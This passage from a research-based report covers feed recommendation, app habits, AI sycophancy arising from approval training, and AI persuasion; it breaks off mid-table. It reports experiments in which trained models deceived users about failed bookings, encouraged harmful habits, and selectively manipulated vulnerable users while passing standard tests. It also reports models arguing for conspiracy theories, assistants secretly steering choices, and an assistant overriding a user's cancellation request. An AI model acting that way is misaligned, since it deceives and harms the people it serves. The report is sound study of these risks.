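Liu and colleagues stress that sessions of 15 to 30 minutes cannot rule out effects over years, or on a small number of vulnerable people. Evidence about such people is harder to interpret. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) compared a year of viewing by 52 Americans who had become more willing to support illegal or violent political action with that of 286 whose attitudes had stayed about the same. The first group's videos contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance, but this may be because people who are becoming more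 extreme seek out angrier videos. The first group's videos also became less angry over the year, whereas a steady descent into extreme content would be expected to make them angrier.

On present evidence, a feed can change some opinions by a few percentage points and some feelings by a few degrees. There is much less evidence that recommendations radicalise large numbers of ordinary viewers.

### How apps form habits

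The evidence is stronger that people use these services more than they want to. Someone forms a habit by repeating an action in the same situation until the situation prompts it without a decision. Several common features of apps encourage this:

- Notifications give people a reason to open an app when they were doing something else. After enough of them, Ruth may check her phone whenever she is bored, whether or not it has buzzed.
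- Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user nears the end of the page. Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can’t Stop*, describe it as a feature that substantially extends screen time. It removes the natural pause at which she might have asked herself whether to go on.
- Autoplay makes continuing the default. Ruth has to act to stop watching, while another clip takes no effort at all.
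- Intermittent rewards keep her checking. Most of the time she finds nothing much, but now and then there is a message from a friend or a very funny clip. In laboratory experiments, animals that got food unpredictably kept pressing a lever for longer after the food stopped than animals that had got it every time.

Posts naturally vary in quality, as do emails and letters, so a feed can be unpredictable without the company planning it. Autoplay is a deliberate choice, and the company can test whether it raises viewing time. According to Business Today's *Can't stop doomscrolling on Instagram?* (2026), Meta's executives said that users were spending over 10% more time on Instagram than a year before and credited AI-powered recommendations. The extra time could come from better videos or from stronger impulses, as in the model of the two selves.

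### Measuring unwanted use

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) found a way to tell the difference in *Digital Addiction*. They define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and a self-control problem means that a person uses something more than they would have chosen in advance. Ruth planned to be asleep by eleven, so her viewing after eleven is a self-control problem in this sense.

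In 2020, the three economists installed an app on the phones of about 2,000 American adults to track their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists randomly assigned participants to each of the experiment's two parts.

To measure habit formation, the economists paid some people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes a day less.

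To measure self-control problems, the researchers let some people set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override it immediately. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Average use in the group that could set limits fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Someone who always used the apps as much as they had planned would have no reason to pay for it.

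The economists then combined these results in a model to estimate what would happen if people had no self-control problems at all. A rough calculation shows the reasoning. Each minute a day that people gave up during the paid period led to a further saving of 19/56 of a minute in the next period and 12/56 in the one after. If the effect continued to fade at the same rate, the later savings would add up to about 0.9 minutes:

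19/56 + 12/56 + … ≈ 0.9

A permanent cut of 22 minutes a day would therefore grow to about 42 minutes (22 × 1.9) as the habit weakened. The full model gives 48 minutes a day, or 31% of the time people spent on these apps.

The 31% is thus a projection, unlike the 16% reduction, which was measured. If habits amplified the effect of the limits, that effect should have grown during the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation. The 31% may also be too low, because the model assumes that the limits removed every lapse, which is unlikely, and because the estimate rises when the economists adjust the sample to resemble the American population.

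Participants varied widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper based on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. The estimate may not hold for teenagers or for today's feeds, because the participants were adults who volunteered during the first months of the pandemic, before short videos became so common.

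Of the three findings, use against one's own wishes bears most directly on autonomy. Competency includes being able to act on one's intentions, and many people were willing to pay for help doing so. But the experiment did not compare apps with and without autoplay or infinite scroll, so it cannot show how much of the unwanted use those features cause, and the 31% figure is not a measure of manipulation. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms, but Allcott and colleagues still call for more research to distinguish features that weaken self-control from those people simply enjoy.

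Participants underestimated their future use by only about 4%, so they mostly knew how much they would use the app and still did not stop. If an app is manipulating such people, the account of manipulation based on decision-making power fits them better than the one that requires secrecy.

Small delays might help them without taking away their choice. In some versions of the economists' time limits, participants had to wait two, five or twenty minutes before they could extend a session. If temptation fades quickly, a two-minute wait will bring a person's decision closer to the one they would have made in advance. People can usually override Apple's and Google's built-in limits immediately.

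### Platforms people would prefer not to exist

People can also use a platform unwillingly without any lapse of self-control. Suppose Ruth would want $50 to leave a social network for a month, because her friends would still be making plans there. If everyone else left too, she would miss nothing, and she might pay $20 for that to happen. She looks like a satisfied customer because she uses the network every day, but she would prefer that it didn't exist.

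Many people may stay on social media because leaving while others remain would mean missing out. Allcott and colleagues discuss evidence for this from a 2025 study by Leonardo Bursztyn and other economists. It found that users appear to benefit from social media when each person's choice is considered separately, but that the benefit becomes a loss once the harm to people who stay off the platforms is included.

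This is another way in which revealed preference can mislead, but it has less to do with Ruth's ability to decide. She understands her options and picks the better one. Her complaint is that other people's choices have left her with poor options. Neither a time limit nor stronger willpower would improve them, but a group of friends who agreed to leave together could. Allcott and colleagues cite Wait Until 8th, an American pledge by parents not to give their children smartphones until the end of eighth grade. It takes effect only when at least ten families from the same school year have signed.

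### Effects on wellbeing

Using social media less improves wellbeing slightly on average, but not on every measure. In the 2020 experiment, paying people to cut their use improved an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. The gain came mainly from better concentration. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly when measured separately. Time limits, which reduced use by less, had no significant effect on the index.

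Trials in which people quit entirely produced similar figures. According to Allcott and colleagues, four weeks without Facebook improved wellbeing by 0.09 SD in one study, and a further five weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved it by about 0.05 SD in another. Changing the feed seems to matter even less. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing after several months of alternative ranking, and Gauthier and colleagues found none from turning X's algorithm on or off.

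People can overuse something and still benefit from it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, but they also cite estimates that a single platform provides benefits worth from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

Wellbeing is also less directly related to autonomy than unwanted use is. As with Ruth's mattress, a person's contentment with the result of a choice does not show that the choice was their own.

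These trials may miss the most serious harm. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that they usually measure what happens when one person quits social media while her friends keep using it. Critics worry more about what happened when nearly all American teenagers started using it, which may have changed friendships and the wider culture even for those who stayed away. A girl who quits alone does not get the social life her school would have had without social media, and she may feel lonelier than before.

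School phone bans come closer to testing this, because they affect a whole group of friends at once. Allcott and colleagues cite several recent studies in which such restrictions improved pupils' wellbeing, academic performance or both. But the bans also stop messages and games during the school day, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of feeds.

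## How training on approval can teach an assistant to please or manipulate

Companies train feeds mainly on what people do, and AI assistants largely on what people think of the replies. Users can give a low rating to a reply that held their attention but did them no good. But they also tend to give high ratings to replies that flatter them, so training on approval can encourage sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

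### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose Ruth has shouted at her flatmate about some dirty dishes and asks an assistant whether she was wrong. One possible reply tells her that anyone would have lost patience. Another says that her annoyance is understandable but that she should apologise. Training affects which reply she is likely to get, usually in four steps:

1. Developers take a language model that can continue any text and train it on examples of good replies.
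2. The model writes several replies to the same message. Paid raters, or another model following written guidelines, choose the best.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each reply a score.
4. The assistant writes replies to new messages and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

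The scores usually have a simple relationship to the raters' choices:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A lead of one point means that raters would choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%.

The last step, reinforcement learning, can exaggerate a slight preference. If 55% of raters prefer the reassuring reply to Ruth, it scores only 0.2 points higher, but reinforcement learning trains the assistant towards the higher-scoring reply however small the gap. Without any restraint, the assistant would end up reassuring her every time. Developers usually penalise the assistant for moving too far from the original model, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

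Companies also combine several rewards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Some of its data comes from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Where approval and benefit come apart

Ruth will probably rate the reply about her flatmate before speaking to the flatmate, so her rating cannot reflect how the advice turned out. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason why approval can be a poor guide to benefit. People also like replies that support their existing views, and they often can't see what an assistant has done. Someone who reads that their flight is booked may click thumbs up without checking.

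Clicks and ratings have similar faults. Ratings are closer to people's stated preferences, and ranking posts by stated preferences made feeds less angry in the Twitter audit. But flattery is harder to correct this way, because people may sincerely think the flattering reply was better.

An assistant can also adapt to its user more closely than a feed can, because it composes each reply to fit what Ruth has just told it. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) hypothesise that this, together with memory of earlier conversations, may create a tighter feedback loop than a feed does, but they do not measure it.

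Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can only learn what pleases raters in general. When the user is the rater, the conversation contains clues about what will please that person.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns from users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the assistant directly on this feedback without a separate reward model, and repeated the process.

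| Task | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Say that the booking worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a decision | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
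| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had behaved well in almost all of these conversations, except some about risky decisions. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues call it feedback gaming, which means getting good feedback by influencing users in ways that don't benefit them.

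Every user in these tests rewarded the bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for the therapy-style conversations, since many people would prefer honest advice, so the researchers repeated that task with two kinds of user. Each conversation began with notes about the person, like those an assistant might keep from earlier chats. Users described as easily led or too dependent on the chatbot gave high ratings to encouragement, while those described as independent rated good advice more highly.

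Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to do this even without being told outright that those users were gullible.

### Why it pays to target a few people

A simple calculation shows why training can lead to this. Suppose that honest replies earn an average rating of 0.70 from everyone. Manipulative replies earn 1.0 from the vulnerable 2% and 0.2 from the rest. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the experiment.)

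| Strategy | Calculation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| Manipulate only the vulnerable | 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 1.0 | 0.706 |
| Manipulate everyone | 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 1.0 | 0.216 |

Manipulating every user would sharply lower the average rating, but manipulating only vulnerable users would make it slightly higher than honesty would. A company that looked only at the average would see a rise of less than 1%, and 98% of its users would have no reason to complain.

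The strategy requires the system to tell users apart. If *p* is the probability that Ruth is vulnerable, manipulating her pays when:

*p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 0.2 > 0.70

This is true when *p* is above 62.5%. With no information about her, *p* is 2% and honesty has the higher expected reward. A few remarks about how much she relies on the assistant could raise *p* above the threshold, so memory that makes an assistant more useful can also make manipulation more rewarding than honesty. The simulated news recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's study was similarly selective, provoking partisans but not centrists.

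Selective behaviour is also hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues also asked a model to write out its reasoning before replying, after training it on users of whom 10% were vulnerable. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it described deceiving people for their own benefit. This looks like the intent that Susser and colleagues require for manipulation, but Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. Klenk's account is easier to apply, because the training rewarded high ratings whether or not a reply gave the user good reasons.

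### Simulated users and imperfect filters

The experiment shows that this behaviour can develop but doesn't measure how common it is. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky action always had a good experience. Simulated users also rated every reply, whereas most real people rarely rate one, so the signal from a small group could be much weaker. The models were small even for 2024, though the researchers got similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters. They cite a separate study in which training on real people's ratings taught models to mislead their raters about factual and coding questions.

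One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.

The other remedy used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it failed in two ways. In the booking task, the model stopped saying that failed bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them from borderline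 examples that had passed. In both cases, users still rewarded harmful behaviour, so training reinforced what the filter missed.

### The GPT-4o update

A real product showed a milder version of the problem in 2025. On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The release finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. It changed the standing instructions that the model received with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

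The update combined several changes, including to how the model used memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

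Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. The company later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI changed several things at once and published no separate figures, so its account does not show how much of the damage came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It does confirm that a test based on users' approval can favour a sycophantic model. Nothing in the account suggests that the model had learned to target vulnerable people, as the model in the experiment had. People noticed the failure within days partly because it affected so many of them. A version that flattered only 2% of users might have lasted much longer.

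### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human replies approved 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points, which would make it about 87%. On 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

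The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one case in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said no, praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

These rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. For the general advice questions, that left a median of 885 replies per model out of 3,027, so most replies apparently took no clear side.

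Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows how much higher or lower people rated themselves after approval than after disapproval, on a scale from 1 to 7.

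| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Of the participants who had read disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. Yet people rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the approving model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. A company that chose between the models by ratings or return visits would therefore keep the approving one.

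In one of the experiments, the researchers told some people that an AI had written the reply and others that a person had. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Participants often described the sycophantic models as objective or fair. This is a loss of independent judgement, because Ruth might ask an assistant about her flatmate to get a view other than her own, and a sycophantic one would tend to agree with her.

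Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison had no neutral reply, so some of the difference may have come from disapproval making people less confident rather than approval making them more confident. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral assistant, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one of its studies, with 1,099 participants, people who had discussed a conflict once with the sycophantic assistant were no more likely to blame the other person than those who had used the neutral one, and no less likely to consider that person's point of view. In a three-week trial, users of the sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their views than users of an assistant that challenged them, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one.

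Flattery may therefore do harm mainly by replacing useful correction. If Ruth was in the wrong, a reassuring reply might leave her no more stubborn than a neutral one would, but she would still miss a correction that could have led her to apologise.

### Sycophancy in late 2026

Developers report progress in reducing sycophancy. In June 2026, Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" from Sonnet 4.6. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists reductions in sycophancy of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users for GPT-5's main model, which OpenAI released in 2025.

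Independent tests are less encouraging. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky, 2026) describes a study by two researchers, one at Stanford, who tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 for 50 well-known weaknesses. Nearly half of the weaknesses had practically disappeared from the newer models, but three had grown, including sycophancy. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) covers a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate science when users disagreed. According to TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), researchers in Cincinnati and Texas got models to agree that the Earth is flat by repeating the claim over several turns, though the University of Cincinnati says companies have made substantial changes since.

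These results can all be correct, because a company usually compares a model with its predecessor, while the outside studies cover many models and different kinds of sycophancy. A model can avoid one kind and still show another, for example by correcting a user who says the Earth is flat but telling Ruth that she was right to shout.

Even a simple pushback test, in which someone disputes a model's correct answer, can be hard to interpret. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates models that give up an answer they know from models that never knew it reliably. A small Llama model failed mainly from lack of knowledge, a small Qwen model failed mainly from sycophancy, and a GPT model failed for both reasons. The best remedy varied with the model and the language, so a single sycophancy score is a poor guide to what a developer should fix.

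After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities. Training for long-term satisfaction should discourage advice that pleases at first and turns out badly, but, as with recommenders, it can also reward changing what users want. Letting users choose a personality may bring the flattery back. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant without labels, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, more often because they felt it understood them than because they found its advice objective.

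Developers can also overcorrect, and an assistant that resists its users is not necessarily better for their autonomy than one that flatters them. Anthropic qualified its good news about Sonnet 5 with a remark about "wet blanket" responses. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies assistants that give more weight to what they have inferred about a user from past conversations than to the user's current request. In one experiment, an assistant was told to write a cancellation letter but wrote one asking for a suspension instead. Three-quarters of the people who received this letter sent it, including 11 who said afterwards that they had wanted to cancel.

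### What approval training improves

Removing approval training would not make assistants more honest. A model trained only to predict text may answer a question with more questions, or repeat a falsehood because it is common. In 2022, OpenAI researchers compared GPT-3, a model of this kind, with InstructGPT, a version they had trained on example replies and human comparisons. Raters preferred InstructGPT even when it was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, though this alone is weak evidence of honesty because raters may also prefer flattery. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on a test of common misconceptions, and it made things up about half as often when working from a supplied text (21% compared with 41%).

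Some of the evidence against approval training also counts in its favour. Llama-3-8B-Instruct behaved well at the start of the experiment on simulated users partly because Meta had already trained it on human preferences. OpenAI blamed its failed update on a change in the balance between rewards, one of which had been restraining sycophancy. Thumbs-down clicks are also useful because they usually mean something has gone wrong. Williams and colleagues add that researchers still don't know how much sycophancy comes from approval training and how much from the text that models had already learned from.

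What an assistant learns therefore depends largely on whose approval is used in training and what they know when they give it. Ruth, still angry about the dishes, may well click thumbs up on the reply that takes her side. A paid rater told to consider the flatmate as well might choose the reply that tells Ruth to apologise.

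## How far conversation with an AI changes beliefs and choices

A sycophantic assistant mostly confirms what people already think. Assistants can also lead people to new views, and researchers have measured how well they do this when told to persuade.

Suppose Ruth's city plans to charge drivers for entering the centre, and she opposes the charge because she sometimes works late, after the last bus. A leaflet about clean air wouldn't address her objection. A campaign's chatbot could ask what bothers her, reply that driving is free after eight in the evening, and keep answering for as long as she wants to argue. If the exemption is real, she has learned something relevant to her objection, and she would be using her own independent judgement if she changed her mind. If the chatbot invented the exemption, it has misled her, though the conversation feels the same to her. If it instead tells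 her that her neighbours will think she is selfish, it exploits her wish to be liked without giving her a reason to think the charge is a good idea.

Researchers can partly separate these kinds of influence by taking away the facts, checking them, or telling people what the chatbot is trying to do.

### Political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest tests. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated the opinion again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for one side of one of 707 issues. People who talked to the most persuasive of the standard models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved 11.8 points further towards its side than a control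 group that had no persuasive conversation.

Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model for GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5.

The researchers also told the models to use different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points.

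One training method in the study closely resembles engagement ranking. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, software generated at least twelve possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without depending on a large company or its safeguards.

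In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved people by 4.6 points more.

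The models' advantage seems to come mainly from producing more text. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims would mean one every 23 seconds, which leaves little time to consider each one.

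During the 2024 US presidential campaign and the 2025 campaigns in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The conversations changed people's preferences more than video advertisements typically do. According to Science in Poland, the effect was about three times as large in Canada and Poland as in the US, perhaps because Americans had already heard so much about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. In Poland, the effect fell by 78% when the model could not cite facts.

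### Personal data

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot persuades people better when it has personal information about them. Participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of these opponents were given such information. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had the information. Without it, GPT-4's lead was smaller and could have been chance. This is weaker evidence for personalisation than the contrast suggests, because the two results may not differ significantly from each other.

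In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of personalisation directly and found it was small. They gave some models a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

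Personalisation had a smaller effect than the results for personality-matched advertisements might suggest, but a conversation already reveals much of what a persuader needs, and Ruth will mention her late shifts herself. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, also reports mixed results and suggests asking which kind of personalisation works best rather than whether it works at all. An assistant that remembers months of private conversations would know far more about Ruth than the models in these studies knew about their participants, so the small effect may not hold for it.

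### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check the claims made in the 2025 experiments, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

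The models do not seem to have persuaded people by making false claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The false claims more likely appear because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of good ones.

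People are poor at noticing false claims. In the comparison with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims also left people feeling they had learned a lot, just as true ones did.

This makes it harder to distinguish informing people from exploiting a weakness. If the chatbot tells Ruth about an exemption that does not exist, it appeals to her reasoning, and she may weigh the claim carefully. But its success still depends on her being unable to check its claims as fast as it makes them.

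### Conspiracy theories

The most encouraging evidence concerns people who already believe something false. Experiments published in 2024 found that a short conversation with an AI substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought evidence could do little to change. Costello, Pennycook and Rand investigated why in *Just the Facts* (2026). In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then discussed it with a version of GPT-4. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The table shows how far belief fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

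| Conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the facts was the only change that made a clear difference, although the experiment was too small to detect differences of less than about six points. In a second experiment, with 903 people, a single message that answered the person's own evidence reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated topic.

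It is hard to call this manipulation, because these people knew their own reasons, heard evidence against those reasons and partly changed their minds, even when they knew what the AI was trying to do. The method also seems to work quickly enough to be useful in a crisis. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that the method reduced belief in new conspiracy theories after the attempts to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025.

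Conversation with an AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. Most of the theories were false. The table shows three versions of the experiment with GPT-4o.

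| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, but a simple instruction to be accurate reduced the harmful effect by about two-thirds and hardly reduced the useful one. The instruction worked partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for a theory, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. A fact-checker who examines each claim separately would miss this.

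A further experiment tested four newer models. When instructed to raise belief, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that mostly resists such instructions, but not every developer had done so.

Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments in favour. Their ratings would therefore not have helped identify the chatbot that misled them. But after the experiment with the unprotected model, a second conversation corrected the model's false claims, and belief in the theories fell below its starting level.

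### How long the effects last

Most of the political effect fades. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the election experiments, about a third remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people who had talked to an AI or a human persuader five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance. A lasting change of about two points from one short conversation is notable, but much smaller than the immediate effects that attract most of the attention.

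### From opinions to actions

A changed opinion does not always lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to an AI made people more likely to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The study included 14,779 adults in the UK. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

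The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but raised the signing rate least, by 16.2 points. A mixture of every technique raised it by 23.7 points. The techniques included asking people to plan how they would act, building up from small commitments, and getting people to imagine regretting doing nothing. The researchers compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate link between changing minds and changing behaviour.

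The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Helping someone act on a view she already holds can strengthen her autonomy, and a plan may help in this way. Playing on her fear of regret is more doubtful, because it could make her sign whether or not she thinks the petition deserves her signature.

AI can also persuade people to give away small sums of money. In the comparison with human experts, professional fundraisers got people to give about 7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did, and an AI got them to give 21 pence more. Four and a half months later, neither the fundraisers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation.

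### Assistants with hidden aims

In most of these experiments the AI argued openly for its side. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested assistants that appeared to be helping but had a hidden aim. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

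One version of the assistant tried to help. Another had instructions to secretly steer the person towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions and a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Assistant | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
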